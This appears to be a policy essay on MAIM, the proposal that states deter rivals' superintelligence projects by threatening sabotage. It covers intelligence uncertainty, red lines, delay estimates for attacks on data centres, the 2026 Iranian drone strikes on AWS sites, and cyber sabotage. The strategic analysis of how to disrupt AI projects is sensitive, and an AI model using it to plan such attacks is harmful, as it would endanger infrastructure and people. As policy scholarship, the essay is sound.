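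Public attitudes are another obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials understand superintelligence better, and point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

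Attitudes to nuclear weapons changed after bombs destroyed two cities and everyone could see the results. A comparable demonstration by a superintelligence might come too late for sabotage to help. The claim of self-defence also depends on the developer's intentions, and the developer will deny seeking dominance. An American president who sincerely believes the project is defensive will treat an attack on it as aggression, even if China calls it self-defence.

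### Would the threats make war more likely?

Rehman and colleagues worry most that MAIM would keep both countries permanently close to war, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Neither country could be sure when the other's AI had become intolerable, so each would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because poor information and sudden breakthroughs would still make governments want to attack. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Steps known in advance, talks between governments and inspections would at least give frightened leaders options short of war.

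This argument is persuasive about the motive for attack, since the commitment problem exists whether or not anyone has written a doctrine about it. But Hendrycks and Khoja go too far in saying that escalation is "unavoidable" between rational states that do not cooperate. Delaney's figures give a 42 per cent chance that China would attack effectively, and Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely. If governments would probably have left one another's projects alone, preparing to sabotage them could create a new danger, because hidden access to a rival's network is itself a reason to strike first in a crisis.

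Governments could also adopt some of MAIM's safeguards, such as talks and remote data centres, without threatening anyone. Mazarr would combine them with a promise not to attack and better protection for AI projects. His co-author Karl Mueller also favours resilience in Frelinger and Mueller (2026), *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept inspection unless rivals could pressure them. They may be right that a threat can persuade a reluctant government to negotiate. But Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors after the June 2025 strikes, so a government that carries out its threat could lose the inspections it sought.

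## Detecting how close a rival is

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project at some threshold has to know when the rival reaches it. The rival has to know where the threshold is and believe that others will notice if it crosses. Otherwise, the government may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and a rival that expects to escape notice has little reason to stop.

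### What outsiders can and cannot see

Compute is the easiest part of an AI project to track. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most of the world's advanced AI chips. Because large data centres are also hard to hide, governments and companies can estimate roughly how much compute a competitor has.

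Even an exact count of a rival's chips would leave much unknown. One country may control a data centre in another. The same chips can train a new model, run automated research or answer customers' questions. Better methods also let a developer get more out of each chip. A rival with half as many chips but methods four times as efficient can do twice as much. Anyone who only counts chips will wrongly think that rival is behind.

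| What outsiders can observe | What it suggests | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power use | Approximate computing capacity | Who controls it and for what purpose |
| Chip purchases | Plans to expand | Whether the chips are for research or ordinary services |
| Released models and published test results | The least the developer can do | Whether it has better models that it has not released |
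| Hiring and researchers' activities | The developer's priorities | Whether the research is succeeding, and how much of it AI does |

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. DeepSeek attributed this partly to better algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, notes in AI Frontiers that officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. They learned that they had underestimated DeepSeek because it published the model. If a developer kept a comparable advance secret, its rivals could go on underestimating it.

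Even a spy inside the company would not remove all the uncertainty. MIRI points out that developers themselves cannot reliably predict their next model's abilities, such as how good it will be at finding software vulnerabilities. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, sometimes in ways they did not foresee.

### Attacking a programme that does not exist

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) treats a shift in power as the result of a decision to build a weapon, which costs money now and brings benefits later, whereas in the simplest bargaining models power shifts regardless of what anyone does. If everyone can see that decision, peace holds however large the shift would be, because the threat of a preventive attack stops the rival from starting. If the rival can hide its work, it may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once finished.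 Others know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

Suppose a finished weapon is worth 50 to a government, the programme costs 10, and a rival's attack would mean a loss of 100. If the rival always attacks when it detects a programme, building in secret is worthwhile when the chance of detection is below about 27 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected gain from trying is 10, so the government's promise not to try is hard to believe, even if it is sincere.

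Debs and Monteiro use this theory to explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In their account, the United States mainly wanted to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein from any attempt to remove him. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders no longer trusted their intelligence agencies to detect threats in time. They also feared, on flimsy evidence, that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. The "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government should treat an unlikely but disastrous event as if it were certain.

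In September 2002 Saddam agreed to let in United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. The United States wanted incontrovertible proof that Iraq had disarmed. It became clear only after the invasion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programmes to make them. Saddam had added to the doubt by refusing to acknowledge that he had dismantled his nuclear programme, apparently because he wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to remain unsure.

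Exaggeration could create similar doubts about AI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, notes that companies have strong incentives to promote AGI's potential to attract investment. A foreign government might take a sales pitch as evidence that a company is close to a breakthrough.

Other scholars doubt that the war was a rational response to uncertainty. David Lake, a political scientist, blames bias and self-delusion. He argues that officials in Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes, and that Saddam misjudged American resolve. Debs and Monteiro reply that a rational government could have chosen war given what it knew. But they concede that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would shift power so much. If American leaders feared Iraq too much or wanted war for other reasons, better intelligence might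 not have prevented it.

The United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro explain that North Korea could inflict heavy losses with its conventional forces, and that a bomb would change less there than in Iraq because the United States already had few military options against North Korea. They argue that war becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the cost of war. A war between the United States and China would be far costlier than one with Iraq or North Korea, so uncertainty about AI would lead to war only if leaders expected an enormous shift in power.

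### How often a warning would be right

Suppose 5 per cent of suspected AI projects are near a dangerous threshold, and intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of those projects but also 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, the agencies would flag 40 of the 50 near the threshold and 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30 per cent, would be near the threshold.

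A government that attacked on every warning would attack 95 projects by mistake to stop 40 dangerous ones, and it would miss another ten. The agencies would have classified almost 90 per cent of all projects correctly, but dangerous projects are so rare that false alarms would still outnumber true ones.

| Projects near the threshold | Chance of a flag if near | Chance of a flag if not near | Chance that a flagged project is near |
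|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |

Reducing false alarms makes a warning much more reliable, whereas catching nearly every dangerous project barely helps. A second warning would also help. If two sources made independent errors at the original rates, a project that both flagged would be near the threshold 77 per cent of the time. But two agencies that rely on the same data about chip purchases would tend to make the same mistake, and waiting for a second warning would delay any response.

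A government might attack even if it expected most warnings to be wrong. By the same arithmetic as in Patell and Guest's model, if a rival's success would do ten times as much harm as the conflict, and an attack would certainly stop the project, any chance above 10 per cent that the project is near the threshold justifies an attack. A warning with a 30 per cent chance of being right would therefore be enough. If attacks worked only half the time, the required chance would rise to 20 per cent. More reliable sabotage could thus lead to more mistaken attacks, because governments would act on weaker evidence.

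If the rival's success would do 100 times as much harm, the required chance falls to 1 per cent. In the example, ten of the 865 projects that the agencies did not flag, or about 1.2 per cent, are near the threshold, so the government would have reason to attack even unflagged projects. This is the one percent doctrine applied to AI, and it makes intelligence almost irrelevant to the decision.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If attack follows every warning, a project near the threshold has an 80 per cent chance of being attacked and one that holds back has a 10 per cent chance, so restraint reduces the chance of attack by 70 percentage points. If the agencies flagged 60 per cent of restrained projects, restraint would reduce it by only 20 points. Even at the original 10 per cent rate, a project that never came near the threshold would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm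 over five independent annual assessments.

All these rates are invented. Real agencies could not calculate how often they are right about projects close to superintelligence, because nobody has a record of past cases to check.

### The observability objection to MAIM

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM requires better observation of rivals than governments can manage. Governments would mainly watch compute, chips and data centres, although new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient use of data may matter as much. The United States might see China stockpiling chips, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and prepare to sabotage it, when China was only building a national cloud-computing service. It might also overlook a new architecture that put China far ahead.

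Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies or inspectors to follow. It may also come from many places, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites. Arnold thinks China can track its rival more easily because security at American laboratories is lax. Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, but foreign agencies probably find it harder to get inside those companies. Both governments could spread false information to make their projects look less advanced.

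Espionage creates a further problem because an agent who learns how close a rival is may also learn how to catch up, and the rival cannot tell which the agent was sent to learn. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly tolerated some spying on each other's nuclear forces, but Arnold doubts that they would tolerate it as much if the secrets could decide who dominates the world.

Arnold fears that these uncertainties would lead each side to attack first. A government might expect its rival to attack if the rival thinks the government is close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack before that happens. As in other crises, this motive is strong only if attacking first would protect the government's own project or forces.

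Like Rehman and colleagues, Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. But a policy of acting on warnings turns intelligence errors into attacks, so it depends more on accurate information than a policy of protecting one's own projects does.

### Where to draw a red line

*Refining MAIM*, which MIRI published as the author's view rather than the institute's, gives three conditions for a workable red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others must be able to monitor the line, and governments must be able to communicate it clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line.

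The essay argues that this line comes very late. If automated research could quickly lead to superintelligence, governments would have little time to notice and respond. Automation also grows gradually. If AI's share of research rises by a few percentage points every few months, no single increase may seem to justify an attack. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants in pieces too small to provoke a response.

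*Refining MAIM* therefore recommends earlier lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, and sabotage would have more time to work. But such limits would stop advanced AI from being developed at all and delay its benefits. They would also require a rival to give up much more than fully automated research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, not the days or weeks that some critics fear. If that were still too short, they say, inspections could help governments enforce earlier red lines. These projections are about something that has never happened, and a rival would have less time for sabotage than the full projected interval. If the process took six months and the rival needed four to detect it and confirm what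 it had found, it would have only two left to decide and act.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. Laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour, and governments could clarify their limits in regular talks. But courts settle what "reasonable" means in disputed cases, and no court could do this for rival nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves accept that a threat to attack any project that reached "AGI" would be too vague to be useful.

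Drawing a precise line also has drawbacks. Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a rival can safely approach a clear line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. Leaders also dislike promising a specific response, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats. A rival that stops just short of the line is more dangerous if the line is close to superintelligence. A rival just below a low limit on compute might still be years away from it, while one that had automated almost all its research might be very close.

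| Possible threshold | Can outsiders monitor it? | How much warning would it give? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, through chips, buildings and power use | Potentially years | Better methods achieve the same result with less compute |
| Fully automated AI research | Hardly, without access to the developer | From days to years, depending on the forecast | Automation grows gradually |
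| Specific dangerous capabilities | Only by testing the models | Uncertain | General progress can produce them unexpectedly |

A compute threshold would need regular revision. Suppose governments agree to ban any training run above 100 units of compute because a dangerous system would require that much. If better methods halve the requirement every year, 12.5 units will be enough after three years. The original limit would then allow dangerous training, but lowering it to 12.5 units would also ban many projects that were previously acceptable.

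Specific capabilities are closer to what governments fear. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But a developer can produce one of these capabilities without aiming for it. Training a model to program better may also make it better at AI research, and the developer may not discover this until after training. If a government waits for a test result before acting, the developer may already have copied the finished weights elsewhere.

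### Why civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls in this zone when its civilian and military uses look alike and it is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. Ships and aircraft are easier to regulate because their military versions are usually distinct from civilian ones. AI software that manages a company's deliveries could also help an army move supplies, and drones that monitor crops could scout a battlefield after minor changes.

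Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but only a few, so inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks, aircraft or wider economy. To find out what a general-purpose AI model is for, they might have to examine its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. A government might therefore refuse inspection even if it had nothing forbidden to hide, so outsiders could infer little about its intentions from a refusal.

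Vaynman and Volpe therefore think proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA are fundamentally flawed for general-purpose models. Brundage is more hopeful, because compute is easier to track and new technical methods might confirm that a developer is following the rules without revealing the rest of its work.

The dead zone affects some red lines more than others. MAIM depends on a promise to leave ordinary AI services alone, which would require separating civilian from military projects, whereas a limit on all very large training runs would not. The distinction may also matter less to a government that fears superintelligence itself, since such a government would have reason to fear a commercial laboratory about to build it.

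### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps regards the long period of ambiguity before AGI as the main danger. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and faced repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster development could shorten the ambiguous period before AGI, and that AGI could then help leaders predict how others would react to their decisions.

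Her argument assumes moderate openness, in which governments and leading companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, though not every detail of a rival's methods. She acknowledges that a state may gain by keeping secrets while its rival is open, and that AI systems could reinforce the mistaken beliefs of leaders who trust them too much.

Brundage sees speed as the main danger because it leads competitors to cut corners. He notes that by 2025 outside experts typically had only days or weeks to test new models before release, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change. He also expects AI to alter the strategic situation within weeks or months, which could make a government feel it had to attack on incomplete information.

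They disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so she sees a long period when mistakes could occur. Brundage predicts AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and governments will have little time to develop the openness Kreps wants.

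Openness and speed are also separate choices. Governments could share more information without racing, which would address both writers' worries. Racing without openness could be the worst combination, since each side would have to interpret rapid changes it could barely see.

Whether a faster race is safer depends on how much it raises the yearly risk of a mistaken attack. If a slow race lasts 20 years and the risk is 1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. A three-year race is safer if the yearly risk is 5 per cent, which gives a total of about 14 per cent, but more dangerous if haste and secrecy raise the yearly risk to 10 per cent, which gives about 27 per cent. The two races are equally dangerous when the faster one's yearly risk is about 6.5 per cent.

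## What a physical attack could destroy and how long it would delay a project

A government considering a physical attack on a rival's AI project needs to know how long the attack would delay the project. An attack can destroy buildings and chips, but the owner can keep copies of the trained model elsewhere. Even a very destructive attack may therefore set the project back less than the damage suggests.

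### The parts of an AI project

The biggest training clusters concentrate a lot of equipment in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 clusters of AI chips, each on a single campus. The leading one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. It needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. Destroying such a campus could stop a training run, but it would remove only a small part of a large country's capacity. The paper estimates that all the clusters it covers make up only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity.

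About 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. If those shares are roughly right, halving American capacity would require China to destroy two and a half times as much computing power as it has.

A data centre also stops working if it loses its power supply. It may take days to repair a cable, but much longer to replace a power station or a large transformer, which manufacturers usually build to order. A power station that serves a data centre may also serve homes and hospitals, so an attack on it would be hard to present as a limited action against AI.

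Chip plants are the most concentrated part of the supply chain and among the slowest to replace, since a new advanced plant takes years to build. But destroying them would not affect the chips a developer already has. It would also hurt many other countries, probably including the attacker, and an attack on plants in Taiwan or South Korea would bring another country into the conflict.

Skilled staff are scarce too, and new researchers need time to learn methods that nobody has written down. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an American superintelligence project would need many Chinese nationals among its top researchers. The project could therefore lose some of its staff in a conflict with China, even if no attack harmed them.

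| Part | How concentrated is it? | Can the owner copy it? | How long would replacement take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their chips | The largest clusters are on single campuses, but total capacity is spread widely | No | Months to years |
| Power supply | Each campus depends on a few connections | No, but it can install backups | Days to years |
| Chip plants | A few companies in a few countries | No | Years |
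| Model weights | One set of files | Yes | Hours or days if a copy survives, otherwise a new training run |
| Code and written methods | Mostly inside each company, though some are public | Yes | Little time if a copy survives |
| Staff and unwritten know-how | A few companies | Only by hiring and teaching | Months to years |

The replacement times are rough, and they also depend on whether the attacks continue.

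### Why the model can survive

The owner of a wrecked data centre can load a copy of the model's weights onto other chips and use it again, whereas a country that loses its enriched uranium has to enrich more.

Storing such a copy is easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. An attacker could not be sure it had found every copy.

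Losing chips would still slow the training of the owner's next model and reduce the number of copies of the present one it could run. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If the developer lost 60 per cent of its chips, it could still run 4,000. That might slow its research considerably, but the developer would keep a capability that its rivals lacked.

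The timing of an attack is very important. An attack a week before training ends and one a week after might destroy the same number of chips, but only the earlier one could keep the owner from having the finished model. Developers regularly save the partly trained weights, so even then, if a recent copy is stored elsewhere, the owner loses only the work done since it was saved and the time it takes to find other chips.

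### Estimating the delay

Suppose a rival's compute grows 2.5 times a year. If an attack destroys 60 per cent of it, the remaining 40 per cent is what the rival had one year earlier, because 1 divided by 2.5 is 0.4. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the rival is one year behind where it would have been. In general, if an attack destroys a fraction *f* of a rival's compute, which otherwise grows *g* times a year, the delay in years is

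ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* at 2.5, destroying 30 per cent causes a delay of about five months, and destroying 90 per cent a delay of about two and a half years. Delaney's test for an effective attack, a delay of at least six months, would require the destruction of about 37 per cent.

The growth rate comes from Pilz and colleagues, who measured the performance of clusters that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Their 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 2.7, so a 60 per cent loss would cause a delay of 11 to 13 months. But the rate describes the largest single clusters, not the total compute of any company or country, and it may not last. If the trend continued until 2030, the leading cluster would need nine gigawatts of power, which is the output of about nine nuclear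 reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

The formula also assumes that growth is proportional to the compute that survives. A developer that has already ordered its next chips could recover faster. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and has ordered 150 more for the coming year, and an attack leaves it with 40. If the whole order still arrives, it has 190 units at the end of the year instead of 250, which puts it less than four months behind schedule. If it also receives everything it planned to buy the following year, it ends that year about six weeks behind.

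Replacement chips also perform better than the ones they replace. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading clusters rose by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, if an attack destroyed 120,000 of Colossus's chips, 75,000 new ones could do the same work a year later.

Developers can make up for lost compute in other ways. A developer that used 40 per cent of its chips for research and the rest to serve customers could lose 60 per cent of them and continue its research at full speed by shutting down its services, although it would lose revenue. It could also rent chips abroad. Pilz and colleagues point out that many clusters are available remotely, so a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. To prevent the developer from renting chips, the attacker would have to pressure the countries or companies that supply them.

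Better methods reduce the number of chips a project needs. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, five months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with less than a tenth of the compute. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and followers have the advantage of learning from a leader's published models. Even so, the comparison suggests that a developer with far fewer chips can repeat a recent advance within months.

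The table shows how such assumptions change the delay caused by a 60 per cent loss. The figures for rented compute and improvement in methods are invented.

| What happens after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5 times a year from what remains | 12 months |
| The owner also rents a fifth of its former capacity | 7 months |
| Better methods double the value of each chip every year, but the owner rents nothing | 7 months |
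| The owner rents compute and improves its methods | 4 months |
| Compute grows only 1.6 times a year | 23 months |
| Growth stops for six months, then resumes at 2.5 times a year | 18 months |

The last two rows could apply if sanctions cut off the supply of better chips or if continued attacks prevented repairs. On these assumptions, stopping a rival's supply of new chips for a year would delay the rival about as much as destroying 60 per cent of its existing chips. A government able to do this might therefore have little reason to bomb the rival.

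Twelve months looks like a high estimate of how long a single attack of this size would delay a rich developer that suppliers are still willing to serve. Few single attacks would be that large, because the 60 per cent is a share of everything the developer can use, not just of its biggest campus.

### Comparing the delay with the lead over open models

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Suppose an attack stops the leading developer from improving its models for a year. If other developers keep their usual pace, then about four months after the attack anyone will be able to download a model as good as the leader's best. The leading developer could download it too and continue from there.

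An attacker that wants to keep everyone below a dangerous level would therefore have to stop the leader's competitors as well. An attacker that only wants to catch up might need to delay the leader by just a few months. But if the leader was four months ahead, a 12-month delay would put the attacker eight months ahead. The former leader would then have the same reason to fear the attacker that the attacker had given for striking.

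The four-month figure is a poor guide to some of the capabilities governments fear most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Developers may also have better unreleased models. If the leader stopped publishing new models, followers who learn from them might slow down. A government worried about security could also forbid its companies to publish weights.

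A short delay would matter much more if AI took over AI research. With a tenfold speed-up, a four-month lead could become a gap of more than three years' work at the old pace. Delaying the leader by four months just before it automated its research might let a rival automate at the same time. If the leader had already automated its research, surviving copies of its AI could help it recover by finding better methods, and the formula above would probably overstate the delay.

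### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The first attack came the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran. *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, a Nation Thailand article relaying a Reuters report, describes the strike in the United Arab Emirates as the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

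According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones directly hit two sites in the UAE, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region, but there was no worldwide outage.

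Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three separate zones so customers can keep working if one fails. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. In September Amazon said the damage exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. More than six months after the first strikes, over 130 computing services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and Amazon had restored only five at each location, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

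Customers who had copies of their data recovered much faster than the buildings did. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* quotes AWS as saying that most UAE customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. In Bahrain, AWS had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had not moved in time. Model weights would likewise survive an attack only if the owner had already stored a copy elsewhere.

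Iranian statements presented the strikes as part of the war. According to Fortune (2026), Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including the AI model Claude for some intelligence functions, though this does not show that any of that work took place in the Gulf. Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards gave a second motive after another strike in Bahrain at the start of April, calling it retaliation against "espionage" firms for the assassination of Iranians.

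Nothing in these statements suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing AGI. The sites were commercial cloud facilities, and no one has reported that frontier models were being trained there. Iran was already at war, so the attacks are weak evidence that a government would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres in peacetime.

Iran's drone strikes are better evidence about vulnerability. They put large commercial data centres out of action for months, even though Amazon had designed its network to survive the loss of individual buildings. The Wall Street Journal notes that AI data centres are usually much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. But the outage may have lasted so long partly because buildings are hard to repair in a war zone. A developer might recover sooner from a single attack, especially if its chips were undamaged and it could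 move them.

Fear of further attacks can also slow construction at sites that nobody has hit. In April Iran's armed forces warned that they might attack Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. People familiar with the project told The Wall Street Journal in September that OpenAI, its intended first tenant, still had not signed a lease, though OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress in the country. Private investors can take their money elsewhere, but a government that believes its survival depends on AI may keep building.

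### Burying and dispersing data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protecting a large AI project from attack is impractical. They say above-ground data centres cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be difficult to cool and very hard to enlarge later. They cite no source for the time and cost estimates.

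The extra cost of protection might not deter a government or company already prepared to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a data center. At the Wall Street Journal's estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, an ordinary five-gigawatt campus would cost at least $250 billion. Pilz and colleagues project that the hardware alone for the leading cluster will cost about $200 billion in 2030.

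Time is a bigger problem. If an ordinary data centre takes one year to build, an underground one would take three to five. At the growth rate Pilz and colleagues measured, leading clusters would become 6 to 39 times as powerful during the extra two to four years. An underground site designed to match today's largest cluster would therefore be far behind by the time it opened, and one designed to match future clusters would require a large investment based on a guess about what future chips will need.

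However, an owner could bury a small site that stores a finished model's weights and runs some copies of it, even if the largest training runs had to stay above ground. An attacker would then find it almost impossible to destroy an existing capability, though they could still slow the development of the next one.

The UAE is considering burial and dispersal. It originally planned a five-gigawatt campus on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Since the Iranian attacks, officials have been revising the plan and will probably spread most of the project across the country, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. They may put some sites underground or inside mountains, and they plan to add air defences. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is proceeding as planned. Reuters could not find out how the changes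 would affect cost or timing, so the revisions do not yet show that the estimates of Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong. Protection that works against Iranian drones might also fail against a great power's missiles.

Spreading a training run across several sites makes it less efficient. Chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, and Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that longer distances between them slow these exchanges, so the same budget buys less useful computing. But the need for electricity is pushing developers towards multiple sites anyway. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do this if no single site can get enough power. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres, although it linked them with its own fast network.

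Suppose a developer replaces one large campus with five smaller ones and loses 20 per cent of its useful computing power. If its computing power grows 2.5 times a year, this loss sets it back about three months. An attack that then destroys one of the five sites sets it back about another three months. A successful attack on the single campus could have destroyed all its computing power. The initial three-month delay may be acceptable to a government that expects an attack but too long for a company that does not.

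If developers disperse their facilities, an attacker will have to hit more places to cause the same delay, and the attack will look more like a general war. That may discourage an attack on a finished network, but building the network could provoke one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. A rival that saw years of digging might conclude that it had to attack before the new site opened.

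## Cyberattack as a means of sabotage and as the feared capability

A cyberattack could ruin a training run without killing anyone or wrecking a building, and the attacker could deny it. Hacking is therefore the most plausible way for one nuclear power to sabotage another's AI project. AI systems are also getting better at hacking, and governments may come to fear this ability in a rival's AI enough to attack the project developing it.

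### Preparing an attack that may not work

A cyberattack on a well-defended target usually has to fit the software that runs there, whereas the same bomb can destroy many kinds of building. According to *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019), the attacker must find a way into the network, study it and design a tool for it. Gathering the intelligence may take a hundred times as much effort as the attack itself. Stuxnet spread to computers around the world but damaged centrifuges only at Natanz, because its designers had tailored it to the equipment there.

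Access can also disappear without warning, since a routine software update may close the gap the attacker relies on. Borghard and Lonergan quote General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, who said in 2019 that his organisation's cyber capabilities rarely lasted six months. Suppose a government has secret access to five data centres and must disable all five to stop a project. If each way in has an independent 10 per cent chance of closing every month, each has a 53 per cent chance of lasting six months, but the chance that all five last is 4 per cent. The government would have to keep finding new ways in to maintain its threat.

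An attacker may not know how much damage its cyberattack has done. The political scientist Joseph Nye notes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that air forces can assess bomb damage, whereas a cyberattack on air defences leaves the attacker unsure how well it has worked. A developer might restore a saved copy of its model within days and let the attacker believe the damage was worse.

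The defender can be just as uncertain. Nye points out that it is sometimes hard to tell in advance whether malicious code is meant for espionage or sabotage. A developer that finds such code may conclude that a rival is about to wreck its project, when the rival only wanted to see how far the work had got. Even espionage, the lowest step on MAIM's escalation ladder, could therefore look like preparation for a higher one.

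### A threat too secret to deter

Unlike a new tank, a hidden way into an enemy's network stops working if the enemy learns about it and closes it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the choice this creates. A government that keeps such a capability secret cannot deter anyone with it. If it announces the capability without proof, the rival may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the capability, the rival may find and fix the weakness. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed it to the Soviet Union, the United States needed years to recover some of the ability.

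This is a serious problem for MAIM. In the earlier example, sabotage without further punishment had to be between 75 and 95 per cent likely to work before it would deter a bid for dominance. A rival that cannot examine the threat has little reason to think it that likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with minor sabotage to show resolve, but each demonstration may close off access that the government would need later. Even without identifying the attacker, the victim can punish it by publishing its code. Nye observes that others can then fix the flaw, which makes a tool that was expensive to develop worthless.

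*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and the adversary may be unable to counter it. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Soviet officials were lying about it. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and changing the Soviet communications system would have been slow and expensive. Access to a rival's best-protected AI cluster looks like the opposite case, because it would be hard to replace and the rival might easily shut it off.

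Deception can ease the dilemma for a while. In the 1980s the United States apparently let Soviet intelligence learn that American stealth aircraft worked, but misled it about how they worked. A saboteur might likewise let a rival see the effect of an attack but not the method.

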